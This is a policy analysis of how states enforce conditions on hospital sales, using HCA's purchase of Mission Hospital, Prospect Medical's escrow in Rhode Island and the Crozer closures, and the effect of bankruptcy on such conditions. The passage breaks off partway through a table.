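Over six years, the first minimum requires about $5.2 million more care than the last. The fair choice depends on why Millbrook's charity care was falling, so the state should find out before it picks the years. If more of the hospital's patients had gained insurance, a five-year average would require more charity care than patients now need. If the seller was short of cash and turning poor patients away, using 2025 alone would base the minimum on a year when the hospital provided too little.

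Letting the owner count charges (the hospital's list prices) instead of costs weakens the requirement more. Suppose Millbrook's list prices were four times its costs before the sale. If the minimum were based on costs, an owner allowed to count charges could meet the $2.02 million requirement with care that cost only $504,000.

Using charges on both sides of the comparison lets the owner erase a shortfall by raising list prices, though the method looks fairer. In charges, the three-year average is $7.6 million, which inflation raises to $8.06 million by 2028. If the owner has raised list prices to five times its costs, the same $1.7 million of care counts as $8.5 million, and the $316,000 shortfall disappears without any patient receiving extra treatment.

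This is a realistic worry. *Lessons Learned from HCA’s Purchase of Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina* (Hall, 2025) found that HCA had raised Mission's markups over cost to the top of the range for similar hospitals. The Seton decision sensibly counts costs, using the method the state already required for hospitals' annual reports.

The enforcer also has to check which unpaid bills count as charity care. A bill is charity care if the patient could not pay it, and bad debt if the patient could have paid but did not. Hospitals have some room to reclassify bills. According to Hall, reports that charity care had not declined at Mission appear to come from such a change in accounting. The share of the hospital's services that it classified as charitable fell from 5.8% in 2018 to 1.6% in 2022. An enforcer who looks only at the dollar total would miss such reclassification, so someone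 should examine a sample of patient accounts every year.

### What HCA promised in Asheville

Mission's board chose to sell while the system was financially sound because it doubted that Mission could keep up its quality for long as an independent system. HCA paid $1.5 billion for the 815-bed hospital in Asheville, five small hospitals in the surrounding counties and some related facilities. The Asheville hospital provides almost 90% of hospital care for people in Buncombe and Madison counties, so unhappy patients there have few alternatives. It is also the only Level II trauma center in western North Carolina, which means it must be ready to treat serious injuries at any hour.

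Some of HCA's fifteen commitments were easy to check, such as building a replacement for one of the small hospitals and a new psychiatric hospital, both of which it completed. The promise on services was much harder to check. For ten years HCA "shall not discontinue the provision of" a list of services that includes emergency, trauma and cancer care.

The N.C. Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026) quotes at length the emails that produced this wording. In August 2018 Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, wanted the contract to protect the hospital's services in general terms, roughly as they stood. HCA insisted on a literal list. Paulus gave way, and wrote that he was trusting HCA to continue the many obvious things the list left out.

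A lawyer in the attorney general's office noticed the gap before the sale closed. She told her colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to maintain services at current levels, and added, "That's not what the APA says" (the asset purchase agreement). The attorney general later won other improvements to the deal, but the clause and the list for the Asheville hospital did not change. The problem was probably easiest to fix before the sale closed, though HCA had told the state that it would not have agreed to maintain current levels.

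The agreement also created local boards to watch over the hospitals. To discontinue a listed service in Asheville, HCA needs written consent from an advisory board, which has equal numbers of members from the seller's and buyer's sides. Each of the five smaller hospitals has its own advisory board, which shares the power of consent with the independent monitor. But HCA only has to ask for consent if it accepts that it is discontinuing a service, and it reads the contract as allowing large cuts to a service before consent is required.

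### Four years without a finding

Nine months after the sale, the public did not know whether Mission had a monitor, according to Mountain Xpress. The monitor was Gibbins Advisors, a consultancy that specializes in hospital operations and restructuring and is based in Nashville, as is HCA. WUNC (2024) reported that Gibbins found no noncompliance for four years in a row.

In a June 2023 letter to Gibbins, the attorney general's office complained that the firm had not published a report for 2022 and that its website listed no activity since the summer of 2021 (North Carolina Department of Justice, 2023). Gibbins told HCA in advance when it would visit. Its quarterly meetings with the attorney general's staff sometimes did not happen. Residents of one county had set up their own group to do what they thought the monitor should be doing. The office could only request changes, because Gibbins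 worked for Dogwood.

That October, doctors, nurses and patients asked Gibbins at a public meeting to look into the quality of care. Ronald Winters, Gibbins's chief executive, repeatedly answered that quality was not among the fifteen commitments, Mountain Xpress reported.

There is no good evidence that Gibbins, the monitor, favored HCA, and Winters had a point about the contract. Jones reports in *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care* that HCA's lawyers later made the same argument in court, calling the agreement "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required". Even a bolder monitor would have had no agreed standard of quality to apply. The fairer criticism of Gibbins is that it collected little evidence. Unannounced visits and regular staffing records would have been useful whatever the contract turned out to mean.

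Dogwood then expanded the monitor's role, and Gibbins did not apply to stay on. Affiliated Monitors took over in April 2024, with a team that included a former deputy attorney general of Rhode Island and a former hospital administrator.

### The second monitor

Affiliated's first problem was getting information. Dogwood sent HCA a request on Affiliated's behalf on 5 March 2024. HCA answered on 24 May, eighty days later, and a footer on every page described the answers as for discussion only and subject to change. HCA removed the footer when Affiliated asked about it. Affiliated also gave HCA a list of people it wanted to interview, and HCA scheduled one interview. Jones reported that HCA has separately objected to a demand from the attorney general, arguing that questions about compliance with a contract fall outside his authority. The Seton decision avoids that argument by making the duty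 to provide information a condition in its own right.

The lead monitor, Gerald Coyne, told Clifford (2026) that during the review of 2025 HCA still withheld some records as privileged or proprietary and simply declined to produce others. HCA said that it had provided every document the monitor requested.

Affiliated has reported potential noncompliance every year. It says "potential" because the agreement does, and because only a court can decide whether HCA broke the contract. In its latest report, released in July 2026 and covering 2025, Affiliated again raised emergency and cancer care, which were already the subject of the state's lawsuit, and added a program that helps injured employees return to work. That program had treated no patients after 1 April 2025, according to 828newsNOW. HCA said that a contract with an employer had ended and argued that the program still existed because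 it could restart if another employer signed up. Affiliated concluded that HCA had in practice discontinued it.

The report also found that Mission had not been in good standing with Medicare throughout 2025, which the agreement requires. Federal inspectors have issued four "immediate jeopardy" findings against the hospital in five years, most recently in January 2026, according to Carolina Journal's *Retiring judge allows Jackson’s Asheville hospital lawsuit to proceed*. Such a finding means that a hospital's failures have put patients at risk of serious harm, and the hospital can lose its federal funding as a result. Good standing with Medicare is one of the better tests in the agreement because the monitor can rely on inspectors who have the legal power to enter the building and read the records, instead of judging the quality of care itself.

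The process has had some successes. Affiliated dropped its concerns about charity care after HCA changed its practices and joined a state program on medical debt. At Highlands-Cashiers Hospital, one of the five small hospitals, discussions led HCA to extend its commitment to provide surgery.

### Good ratings and bad experiences

Monitors and residents could disagree so sharply partly because the usual measures of quality also conflicted. Hall found that Mission's overall ratings from the main agencies had not dropped sharply under HCA, although some individual measures had dipped. But patients' ratings of their own experience fell to near the bottom nationally. Hall also saw some signs that the hospital's reporting practices might have raised its scores.

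The staffing figures are clearer. Mission's ratio of patient-care staff to patients fell from above average to the bottom of the range among a group of similar hospitals. Profits recovered from the pandemic to more than $100 million a year, several times their level before the sale. The agreement contained no promise on staffing, so none of this was in itself a breach. Hall notes that such promises are rare because suitable measures are hard to agree on.

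### When a service is still open

The central question in the attorney general's December 2023 lawsuit is how far a service can decline before the owner has discontinued it. HCA argues that it keeps its promise unless it eliminates a service. The state argues that HCA must keep services at or above their level before the sale, and that providing a service so poor that patients cannot use it amounts to discontinuing it.

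In December 2022, the hospital's own oncologists saw 128 new patients. A year later, after most of them had left, the number was ten. As evidence that it still treated complex blood cancers, HCA pointed to at least four patients it had treated in 2023. The state replied that these were emergencies and that the service was otherwise unavailable.

In her July 2026 ruling, Judge Julianna Theall Earp left that choice for trial because she found both readings reasonable. But she rejected HCA's second argument, that a hospital "provides" a service by making space, equipment and staff available to any doctor who wants to use them. She held that HCA must actually make the service available to patients, so it cannot simply blame doctors for leaving.

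Emergency care has a slightly better test, because HCA must keep it "generally consistent" with the trauma program at the time of the sale. The standards for that program allow at most two patients per nurse in intensive care. Two hospital employees testified that three patients per nurse was common, while the chief nursing officer testified that the unit broke the limit less than four times a month. The judge observed that even 48 times a year might not be "generally consistent", and left that question for trial too. A monitor who had collected the rosters every month since 2019 could have told her how often the unit broke the limit.

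HCA also pointed out that Mission had kept its trauma designation throughout 2023. But North Carolina renews the designation only every four years, so it is weak evidence of staffing levels in a particular month.

The state lost one claim for lack of evidence. It had alleged that the hospital did not always have an ear, nose and throat surgeon available, as the trauma standards require, but the judge found nothing in the record to support this for 2023. She knew of a newspaper article about seven surgeons leaving in early 2022, but it was hearsay and covered the wrong year. On-call schedules would probably have settled the point, and a monitor can routinely ask for them.

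California's wording for the Seton hospitals would have avoided some of these disputes. AHMC had to keep at least 18 emergency treatment stations at the larger hospital and at least 20 intensive care beds, and to maintain services at the "types and/or levels" of 1 January 2020. It could not suspend the listed beds. An inspector can count beds in an afternoon, but a bed is not much use without a nurse, so a better condition would also limit how many shifts a year the unit may exceed its staffing ratio. The owner could report the number of such shifts every month, and the monitor could compare it with the payroll.

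McDowell News reported that the Mission case had no trial date after the July ruling. HCA told WFDD (2026) that it was confident it had complied. In October, HCA challenged the state's right to enforce the agreement. Julie Mayfield, a local state senator, described the challenge as "grasping at straws", according to North Carolina Health News.

The promise on services also weakens in early 2029. After that, HCA must continue each listed service in Asheville only until the hospital lacks the qualified doctors or clinical staff to provide it. An owner that had let its specialists leave might then be able to use their absence as an excuse for ending a service. The state therefore has a strong reason to get a ruling on staffing before the ten years are up.

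### The case for lighter monitoring

A monitor costs money, and hospital staff spend time answering its questions. North Carolina once oversaw Mission with much less of both. In 1995 it allowed Mission to merge with its only local competitor, in exchange for limits on costs and profit margins. For two decades state officials compared Mission's accounts with those of similar hospitals and adjusted the limits as conditions changed. Regulators and hospital managers both told Hall that this was not especially burdensome, and Mission was by most accounts an excellent hospital at the time. The legislature repealed the law behind the arrangement in 2015, and HCA bought Mission less than four years later.

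This is decent evidence that a few well-chosen measurable tests can replace a lot of inspection. However, light supervision will look adequate when the owner has no wish to do what the rules forbid. Mission was then a nonprofit with a local board, and its chief executive said it had never come close to the limits.

Another argument against monitors is that they duplicate regulators' work. Hall saw the first signs of improvement at Mission only after the threat to the hospital's Medicare funding and the attorney general's lawsuit, and no monitor's report can do as much as either. But federal inspectors were not checking whether HCA had kept its contract. Affiliated, the monitor, discovered that a protected rehabilitation program had no patients. A state with little money could leave general safety to the inspectors and pay a monitor to check only the promises that no regulator covers.

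### Reading a progress report in Rhode Island

A self-report can be useful if the targets are definite and somebody reads it skeptically. On 18 November 2026, Rhode Island Attorney General Neronha released the first progress report from Brown University Health, a nonprofit hospital system, on its promise to expand primary care. The promise comes from a settlement agreement that the system signed with him in 2025, not from a condition on a conversion, so his remedies presumably depend on that agreement rather than the state's Hospital Conversions Act.

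Brown agreed to hire 15 "net new" primary care providers by the end of 2027 and to add up to 40,000 net new patients. Between October 2025 and June 2026, it hired 14 clinicians, lost 17, and gained fewer than 300 patients, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Neronha expresses concern about Brown Health’s progress report*. If the agreement had counted hires without subtracting departures, Brown could have reported that it had almost met its hiring target.

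Brown submitted the report on 1 July, and Neronha's office spent more than four months asking for further information before publishing it. Brown blamed the departures on retirement, moves out of state and doctors switching to concierge practices, which charge patients a membership fee. It said four more physicians had started by the end of September and seven more clinicians were due to join.

Those eleven would take Brown from three below its starting point to eight above it, but only if nobody else left. About two clinicians left each month in the first eight months. At that rate, Brown would lose another 40 by the end of 2027 and would need about 58 hires in 19 months to reach its target, or about three a month. It has hired fewer than two a month so far. Brown is unlikely to reach the target through recruitment alone, so Neronha was right to treat departures as the main problem.

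The patient target may be harder to enforce. If the agreement itself uses the words "up to 40,000", Brown could argue that the figure is a ceiling and that 300 patients are within it.

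## Prospect Medical Holdings: promises, lawsuits and closures

Prospect Medical Holdings, a for-profit hospital chain based in Los Angeles, made promises to Pennsylvania and Rhode Island about hospitals that had once belonged to charities. It promised to keep the Crozer system's hospitals in Pennsylvania open, and to cover the losses of two hospitals in Rhode Island, until 2026. Rhode Island also made Prospect's owners put up cash. Prospect filed for bankruptcy in January 2025. By the end of May the last Crozer hospitals had closed and 2,651 people had lost their jobs. The Rhode Island hospitals, which employ about 2,400 people, are still open under a nonprofit owner.

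The two systems had the same owner, went into the same bankruptcy and employed similar numbers of people near the end. This makes them good cases for comparing a promise backed by money with one that wasn't, although they also differed in other ways.

### Where the money went

Leonard Green & Partners, a private equity firm, took control of Prospect in 2010. Samuel Lee, Prospect's chief executive, and David Topper, another senior executive, owned most of the remaining shares. The U.S. Senate Budget Committee reported in January 2025 that Prospect had paid its owners $645 million in dividends and stock redemption (buying back the owners' shares). Leonard Green received $424 million of that. According to the Rhode Island Attorney General, most of the shares that Leonard Green and some smaller investors eventually sold had been bought for about $150 million in 2010, so the firm seems to have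 made a large profit.

The largest payment to shareholders came in 2018, when Prospect took on $1.12 billion of debt and paid them $457 million of the borrowed money, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Decision* (2021). The payment equaled about 60 days of operating expenses and left the company with enough cash for about one day. In January 2019 the shareholders had to put $41 million back. Prospect's assets exceeded its liabilities by $67 million in 2017, but by 2020 it owed over $1 billion more than its assets were worth.

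In 2019 Prospect repaid the 2018 debt, which it had taken on to pay its shareholders, by selling hospital buildings in California, Connecticut and Pennsylvania and renting them back. A sale-leaseback like this raises cash once but leaves the hospitals owing rent for years. The landlord, Medical Properties Trust, wrote off $112 million of Prospect's rent for 2022. In the first half of 2023 Prospect could not pay its rent in any of the three states, so it gave the landlord a stake in its managed care business instead.

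The Rhode Island hospitals narrowly avoided a sale-leaseback too. Prospect had also borrowed $113 million from the landlord in 2019, and the Rhode Island buildings would have gone into the same arrangement if Prospect had failed to repay or renegotiate that loan.

### Pennsylvania's ten-year promise

Prospect bought Crozer in 2016 from a nonprofit in Delaware County, just outside Philadelphia. In the purchase agreement it promised to keep the hospitals open for ten years as acute care hospitals, which treat serious short-term illnesses and injuries. But Prospect sold the buildings three years later.

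In 2022 Prospect closed Delaware County Memorial Hospital's maternity, intensive care and surgical units one at a time, then announced that the emergency department would close too. It wanted to turn the building into a behavioral health hospital. That September it also decided to close Springfield Hospital and replace it with an outpatient surgery center.

The Foundation for Delaware County, a local charity, and the state both sued over Prospect's ten-year promise to provide care, but the emergency department still closed for lack of staff. Six years in, two hospitals had stopped providing that care. The lawsuits began after the surgeons and maternity nurses had started to leave, and a judge could not order them to return.

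In February 2024 the two sides agreed to give Prospect 270 days to sell Crozer. This was reasonable to try, because only a solvent owner could have kept the remaining hospitals going for long. But the 270 days took up nearly a third of the time left on the promise, and Prospect ran the hospitals in the meantime.

On 12 March 2024, a Pennsylvania county judge ordered Prospect to place $20 million in escrow to cover rent, taxes and other costs at its Springfield property, where it already owed $1.6 million in taxes. Stern (2024), a Rhode Island judge hearing a similar case, describes the order in *Peter F. Neronha, Rhode Island Attorney General v. Prospect Medical Holdings, Inc*. It came almost three years after Rhode Island obtained its own escrow. By the time of the Pennsylvania order, Prospect had about $4 billion in liabilities and $2 billion in assets. Rhode Island had asked for money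 when the owners needed its approval, but the Pennsylvania judge had to get it from a company that was running out of cash.

No sale closed within the 270 days. Pennsylvania's attorney general sued in October 2024, and Prospect filed for bankruptcy about three months later. Public money kept the remaining hospitals open into the spring while officials looked for a new operator, but they did not find one. The last hospitals closed in April and May 2025, about a year before the promise was due to expire.

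### Rhode Island's second chance

Prospect entered Rhode Island in 2014, when it took an 85% share of a joint venture that owned two hospitals in the Providence area, Roger Williams Medical Center and Our Lady of Fatima Hospital. The attorney general at the time attached conditions to the deal, including $50 million of long-term capital spending, and Prospect met them. In December 2020 Affiliated Monitors, which now monitors Mission Hospital in Asheville, reported that Prospect had shored up aging buildings and attracted new physicians.

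Rhode Island could set new conditions because Leonard Green wanted to sell its stake. In December 2019 Lee and Topper applied to buy out Leonard Green and the minority shareholders, who together owned about 60% of the company, for $11.9 million. The state's Hospital Conversions Act covers a change of control at a hospital's parent company, even when both buyer and seller are for-profit. When Attorney General Peter Neronha reviewed the deal, he could see the dividends, the debt and the rent, whereas the promise in Pennsylvania dated from 2016, before the 2018 dividend.

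If Neronha approved the deal, Leonard Green could walk away from a company it had helped to weaken, but if he refused, the firm would stay in control and the hospitals would be no safer. In June 2021 he approved the deal on condition that the owners first paid for some protection for the hospitals.

Neronha wanted cash because a promise to cover the hospitals' losses depended on Prospect's ability to pay. Together, the hospitals were losing about $25 million a year and relied on their parent company to cover the losses. James Carris, an accountant who advised Neronha, noted that Prospect had sold nearly all its real estate and had very little left to borrow against. He feared a cash crisis within 18 to 24 months and recommended that the owners fund the conditions in advance. When Neronha announced the decision, he asked for "upfront financial commitments – not mere verbal promises", according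 to the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Attorney General imposes unprecedented conditions on hospital ownership change* (2021).

Neronha first demanded $150 million and settled for $80 million, according to GoLocalProv's *Neronha Secures $80M Guarantee From Owners of Fatima and Roger Williams*. Leonard Green had to contribute $34.8 million, including the $10 million it would have received for its shares. The firm therefore put up about $25 million of other money to get out, some of which it could hope to get back. The $34.8 million was about 8% of what the firm had taken out of Prospect, so perhaps Neronha could have held out for more. But an advisory panel to the state health department had recommended approving the deal with no conditions, according to The Public's Radio's *Spending sparked by Rhode Island Attorney General's unprecedented $80M escrow agreement*, so few people can have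 expected $80 million.

Prospect also had to cover the hospitals' operating losses for five years, invest $72 million in them between 2020 and 2026, and charge them no management fees. It had to extend the $113 million loan and remove the sale-leaseback of the Rhode Island hospitals as a repayment option. Any later sale-leaseback would need the attorney general's approval.

### How the escrow worked

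The $80 million went into three accounts. One held $27 million until Prospect repaid federal advances the hospitals had received during the pandemic. Another held $14.2 million as security for the promised capital spending. The state held the remaining $38.8 million in the third until the end of the period. Prospect could not draw on any of this money to run the hospitals. If Prospect failed to meet its financial obligations or became insolvent, Neronha could direct the money to the hospitals.

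Neronha returned money as Prospect met certain conditions. By 2023 the owners had received about $35.2 million, including all of the first account and $8 million from the capital account. About $45 million remained.

Returning the $27 million made sense, because it secured a specific debt and that risk had passed. The capital account is harder for outsiders to judge. In 2023 Neronha's office had still not received its monitor's report on capital spending for the year that ended in September 2022. The office had released other reports by the monitor, the accounting firm RSM, but had redacted the financial details. A lawyer for the hospitals' main union said he could not tell whether Prospect had made the investments. An attorney general who returns part of an escrow should publish the evidence that justifies it, so that the public can check whether the owner complied.

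The escrow was also meant to make Prospect comply with the conditions. In November 2023 Neronha credited it with "significant leverage to ensure compliance", according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Court unseals Attorney General’s lawsuit against owners of Fatima and Roger Williams* (2023). It may have encouraged Prospect to repay the federal advances and spend some money on the buildings. But Prospect let the hospitals' bills pile up even with $45 million at stake. A company that urgently needs cash may not care much about money it might recover in 2026.

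### The fight over unpaid bills

In February 2024 Neronha narrowed his request for an immediate order so that it covered only the condition on unpaid bills. That condition required Prospect to act once "accounts payable days outstanding" went above 90.

Even with this numerical test, Prospect and Neronha disagreed about what to count. Prospect argued that the phrase was a standard accounting term for the average time a business takes to pay. Accountants calculate it by dividing the total owed to suppliers by the average daily operating cost. Neronha looked instead at how much of the debt was at least three months overdue.

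| End of quarter | Average days to pay | Bills at least three months overdue |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 103 | over $11 million |
| June 2023 | 89 | $8.8 million |
| September 2023 | 118 | $19.0 million |
| December 2023 | 128 | $21.5 million |

In June 2023 Prospect passed the test under its own reading, with one day to spare, while it still owed suppliers $8.8 million in old debt. An average lets an owner pay new bills quickly and ignore old ones. By December both methods showed a breach, but Prospect would have had to pay $17.3 million under its own method and $21.5 million under Neronha's. Judge Stern used Prospect's figure for the time being, so the loose wording reduced the hospitals' immediate relief by $4.1 million. A limit on the total amount overdue would have been better.

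The late payments were affecting patients. Prospect's head office sent the hospitals money each week, and the hospitals' chief executive told federal investigators that he never knew how much to expect. In one week the hospitals received $730,000 when they owed their suppliers around $42 million. By late October 2023, 251 suppliers had put the hospitals on credit hold. That month the hospitals canceled nineteen operations for lack of supplies, though they later rescheduled all but one. Senior managers, including the chief nurse and the head of surgery, met at least three times a week to decide which suppliers to pay first.

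Prospect argued that a cyberattack on 1 August 2023 had made compliance impracticable. The attack stopped it from billing for about eight weeks, which delayed more than $450 million of revenue, and it was still waiting for an insurance payment of nearly $49 million. But the attack doesn't explain the whole problem. The hospitals had already exceeded the 90-day limit at the end of 2022, nineteen months after the approval and within the period Carris had worried about. By March 2024 Prospect had also collected about $400 million of the delayed revenue.

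Prospect also objected to the remedy. It argued that the escrow could cover the bills, and that ordering Prospect to pay them could force it into bankruptcy and close the hospitals. Stern replied that using the escrow would reward Prospect for the conduct the escrow was meant to prevent. As for bankruptcy, he thought $17 million was negligible for a company whose liabilities exceeded its assets by about $2 billion. That comparison is a little unfair to Prospect, because a company can operate for years with more debts than assets as long as it has enough cash to meet its payroll.

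Prospect's chief financial officer testified that the company held $138 million in cash but needed it to satisfy California's regulator of managed care plans. Stern objected that Prospect's obligations to Rhode Island were no less important. Prospect presumably gave California priority because California required it to keep the cash on hand, while it could delay the payments required by the Rhode Island condition until a judge intervened.

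Neronha wanted an order requiring payment before trial, which Rhode Island judges grant only when the plaintiff's right is very clear and the need is urgent. Stern excused Neronha from proving irreparable harm because the Act lets the attorney general seek immediate relief. Stern still found such harm in the supply shortages and in the damage to the state's ability to regulate.

On 12 June 2024, seven months after the suit began, Stern ordered Prospect to pay. A month later, Neronha asked the court to hold Prospect in contempt because he had not seen enough evidence of payment. Providence Business News' *Neronha drops motion to hold Prospect in contempt of court ruling* reported that he dropped the request after bank statements, accounts and testimony from a Prospect finance officer showed that the company had complied as of 30 June. Prospect had maintained all along that it had paid.

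The suit worked, though slowly. Prospect filed for bankruptcy six months after the payment. It's hard to know whether the payment hastened the filing, but a company in that condition would probably have failed anyway. If Neronha had waited for the bankruptcy, the suppliers would have had to claim their $17 million alongside Prospect's other creditors.

Rhode Island's conditions kept money flowing to the hospitals but did not make them well run. The order did less for the state of the buildings. In March 2024, while the hearing was in progress, state inspectors found water leaking through a ceiling at Roger Williams into a light fixture with live wires. They declared patients in immediate jeopardy, a finding that stood until the hospital fixed the problem.

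### How the escrow got through the bankruptcy

When Prospect filed for bankruptcy on 11 January 2025, about $50 million remained in escrow. It had presumably grown from $45 million through interest. A court order put the money fully under Neronha's control and reserved it for the hospitals, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's *CharterCARE Hospitals* (2025). (The bankruptcy law behind this comes in the next section.)

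The hospitals also had a buyer, the Centurion Foundation, a nonprofit based in Atlanta. The state approved the sale in June 2024, and the bankruptcy court approved it in February 2025. But Centurion planned to borrow the money, and for most of the year it tried and failed to arrange the loan. On 30 October 2025 Prospect asked the court for permission either to hand the hospitals to the state or to close them by the end of the year.

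The escrow mattered most at this point. Within about a week, Neronha agreed to release up to $3 million to cover November's losses, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Attorney General Neronha reaches agreement to keep Roger Williams and Fatima hospitals* (2025). A further plan covered losses through January. The escrow fund fell from about $51 million in early November to about $40 million when the sale closed in March, or roughly $2.7 million a month, a bit more than the hospitals' usual rate of loss.

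The state tried to find a second buyer in the meantime. Prime Healthcare, which already owned a hospital in Rhode Island, looked at the deal and withdrew. It told Neronha the hurdles were too big to take on at that time, according to Ocean State Media's *Plan to keep struggling Rhode Island hospitals open through January moves ahead*. Neronha said Centurion had offered a greater financial commitment than Prime. Without Centurion, he expected closure or a receivership.

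Centurion still could not close without more public help. At the end of January 2026, Rhode Island's leaders proposed $18 million in state money, which the legislature approved in February as a reserve fund that the bond investors had requested. In the Rhode Island Governor's Office's *Joint Statement on Next Steps in the Potential Sale of Roger Williams* (2026), the state's leaders credited the escrow for the hospitals' survival until then. Centurion completed the purchase on 6 March 2026 with $101 million of bonds, according to CharterCARE's *Sale of Roger Williams Medical Center and Fatima Hospital Now Completed* (2026). CharterCARE is the new local nonprofit that runs the hospitals, under more than 80 conditions.

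### The hospitals since the sale

The new owner's plan is ambitious. Ben Mingle, Centurion's chief executive, said in March that he expected the hospitals to break even within a year, according to Ocean State Media's *‘A good day’*. They had been losing a combined $25 million a year. At that rate, the $40 million left in the fund would alone cover about nineteen months of losses, until the autumn of 2027. The hospitals now also have to pay interest on the bonds. If the rate were 8%, for example, that would add about $8 million a year to CharterCARE's costs.

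In September 2026 a major union was already objecting to the closure of a home health agency (Donnis, 2026, *After deal to keep hospitals open, Rhode Island union disputes closure*). The sale conditions require the new owner to continue all service lines unless the attorney general and the health department agree otherwise. If home health care counts as a service line, the closure needed the consent of both.

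In November more than 200 service and maintenance workers at Roger Williams decided to join a union. One of them said her cost-of-living raise had been 18 cents (Ahlquist, 2026, *Hundreds of Hospital Workers at Roger Williams Medical Center join SEIU 1199NE*). The small raise breached no obligation, but the hospitals need to keep these workers, and higher pay would make it harder to break even.

### The owners' account

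Prospect tended to buy hospitals that were, in the words of Leonard Green partner John Baumer, "often losing money and going out of business". Roger Williams and Fatima had been struggling with losses and old buildings well before Prospect bought them, and their nonprofit owner chose Prospect after a search. Without a buyer, one or both might have closed years earlier. Nonprofit owners close hospitals too, as one did with Memorial Hospital in nearby Pawtucket in 2018.

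There is also some evidence that Prospect kept its promises when it could. It met its 2014 commitments in Rhode Island, as Neronha acknowledged in his 2021 decision. As part of the buyout it made a $70 million pension payment, and the agreement barred dividends for two years or until it had paid another $50 million. Leonard Green sold its shares three and a half years before the bankruptcy, so it did not make the decisions that led to the unpaid bills of 2023.

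The dividends alone probably did not cause Prospect's failure. The company recorded losses of $603 million from 2015 to 2020, more than the $457 million dividend it paid in 2018, and its hospitals depended heavily on government insurance programs. Prospect might eventually have run out of money even if its owners had left the $457 million in the company.

But Prospect would have had several more years to fix its hospitals or sell them in an orderly way. The unpaid bills that the judge ordered Prospect to cover came to less than 4% of the 2018 dividend. The cost of the debt also caused some of the later losses. Prospect's finance chief told the state that its business model was not very different from a nonprofit hospital's. That is hard to accept, because a nonprofit could not have paid the $457 million to shareholders. Leonard Green's departure in 2021 is also a weak defense, because Prospect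 still had the debts and the rent.

### Escrow, buyer or public money?

Neronha said at the closing that the state could not have kept the hospitals open during the bankruptcy without the $80 million escrow. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it. Prospect had asked to close the hospitals by the end of 2025, Centurion wasn't ready until March 2026, and the escrow covered the losses in between.

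The hospitals used only about $11 million of the escrow between November and March, and the legislature approved $18 million for Centurion within weeks, so Rhode Island could perhaps have afforded to replace that $11 million. Replacing the rest would have been much harder. The approved plan gave the hospitals a fund of $66.8 million after the sale, and $50 million of it was to come from the escrow. Legislators would have had to find most of that sum for two hospitals that had been losing money for years.

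In Pennsylvania, public money kept the hospitals running for a few months, but no buyer appeared. Finding a buyer did not guarantee a prompt sale either, since Centurion had state approval for more than twenty months before it completed its purchase.

Prospect's Connecticut hospitals are further evidence that an agreed sale can fail. Yale New Haven Health had agreed to buy three of them, but in June 2024 Prospect sued it for not completing the purchase, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Prospect Medical must pay $17M of unpaid bills in 10 days*. A buyer has good reason to hesitate when the hospitals it agreed to buy are deteriorating. By late 2023 one Connecticut hospital alone had more than $40 million of overdue bills, and suppliers were putting the hospitals on credit hold, as they had in Rhode Island.

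Rhode Island's escrow made a purchase more attractive because the new owner would receive most of the money. The escrow and the willing buyer are therefore connected rather than rival explanations. But the money did not persuade Prime, so Centurion's persistence also mattered.

The states also differed in who owned the hospital buildings, which has received less attention than the escrow. Prospect sold Crozer's real estate in 2019 and fell behind on the rent. It never sold the Rhode Island buildings, and the 2021 conditions stopped it from using them to settle the $113 million loan. A buyer in Rhode Island could therefore get the hospitals without taking on Prospect's rent or negotiating with its landlord. This protection required no cash, so an attorney general who cannot obtain an escrow may still be able to get it.

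Two systems are too few to separate these causes with confidence, and Crozer might have been harder to rescue under any conditions. Most plausibly, the escrow gave Rhode Island time, Centurion used that time, and the state's $18 million completed the deal. The size of the escrow mattered too. Twenty million dollars, the amount the Pennsylvania judge ordered in 2024, would have covered the Rhode Island hospitals' losses that winter but left only about $9 million for the new owner.

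## Whether conditions survive the owner's bankruptcy

Rhode Island's escrow outlasted Prospect's bankruptcy because Prospect had no access to the money. But most conditions are duties, such as keeping an emergency department open, and a bankrupt owner or its buyer can ask a federal judge to remove them. In California, hospitals and the attorney general litigated this issue from 2016 onwards. The state lost two important rulings and later settled several disputes, which left much of the law unresolved.

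### How Chapter 11 affects a condition

Chapter 11 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes its debts or sells its business. The company, now called the "debtor", usually keeps control of its assets, which make up the bankruptcy estate.

Filing for bankruptcy triggers the automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits and debt collection against the debtor. An exception covers governments using their police and regulatory power, so an attorney general can still sue to make a bankrupt hospital obey a condition. A state can also win a fine under this exception, but it can't collect the money and has to wait with the other creditors to be paid.

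The distinction is harder to draw when complying with an order is expensive. In *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984), a federal appeals court let Pennsylvania enforce an order requiring a bankrupt coal company to restore land it had mined, even though the work would cost money. An order to keep an emergency department open is arguably similar. An order to pay overdue bills, like the one Rhode Island won against Prospect before the bankruptcy, looks much more like debt collection.

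The legal form of a condition also matters in bankruptcy. An attorney general who enforces a statutory condition is plainly regulating. But if he sues over a sale contract in a foundation's name, as North Carolina's attorney general did against HCA, a bankrupt owner could argue that he is acting as an ordinary creditor.

A debtor can also reject a contract if both sides still have substantial duties under it. Rejection counts as a breach and gives the other side a claim for damages, which may pay only a few cents on the dollar. Once a hospital sale has closed, the seller has usually done everything it promised, so the purchase agreement may not qualify for rejection. That makes little practical difference, because the debtor can stop performing and leave the seller with the same kind of claim. A debtor cannot reject a statutory condition, because it is not a contract.

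A sale is the bigger threat to the conditions. With the court's approval, a debtor can sell a hospital under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code in a few months or less. The debtor can instead transfer it under a reorganization plan, which creditors vote on and a judge must confirm. That usually takes longer, and a hospital losing money every week may not have the time.

### The provisions each side relies on

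Under section 363(f), a debtor can sell property "free and clear of any interest in such property" that someone else holds, provided the sale meets one of five tests. Hospitals have relied on three of them:

- (f)(1): other law, usually state law, permits a sale free of the interest
- (f)(4): the interest is in genuine dispute
- (f)(5): a court could make the holder accept money instead.

A debtor that wants to remove a condition therefore must show that the condition is an "interest" in the hospital and that the sale passes a test. In reply, the state relies mainly on four other provisions. Congress added the first three in the table in 2005 to stop charities from using bankruptcy to escape state charity law.

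| Provision | What it requires | Does it cover a for-profit debtor? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 363(d)(1) | A nonprofit debtor may sell property only as state law on nonprofit transfers allows | No |
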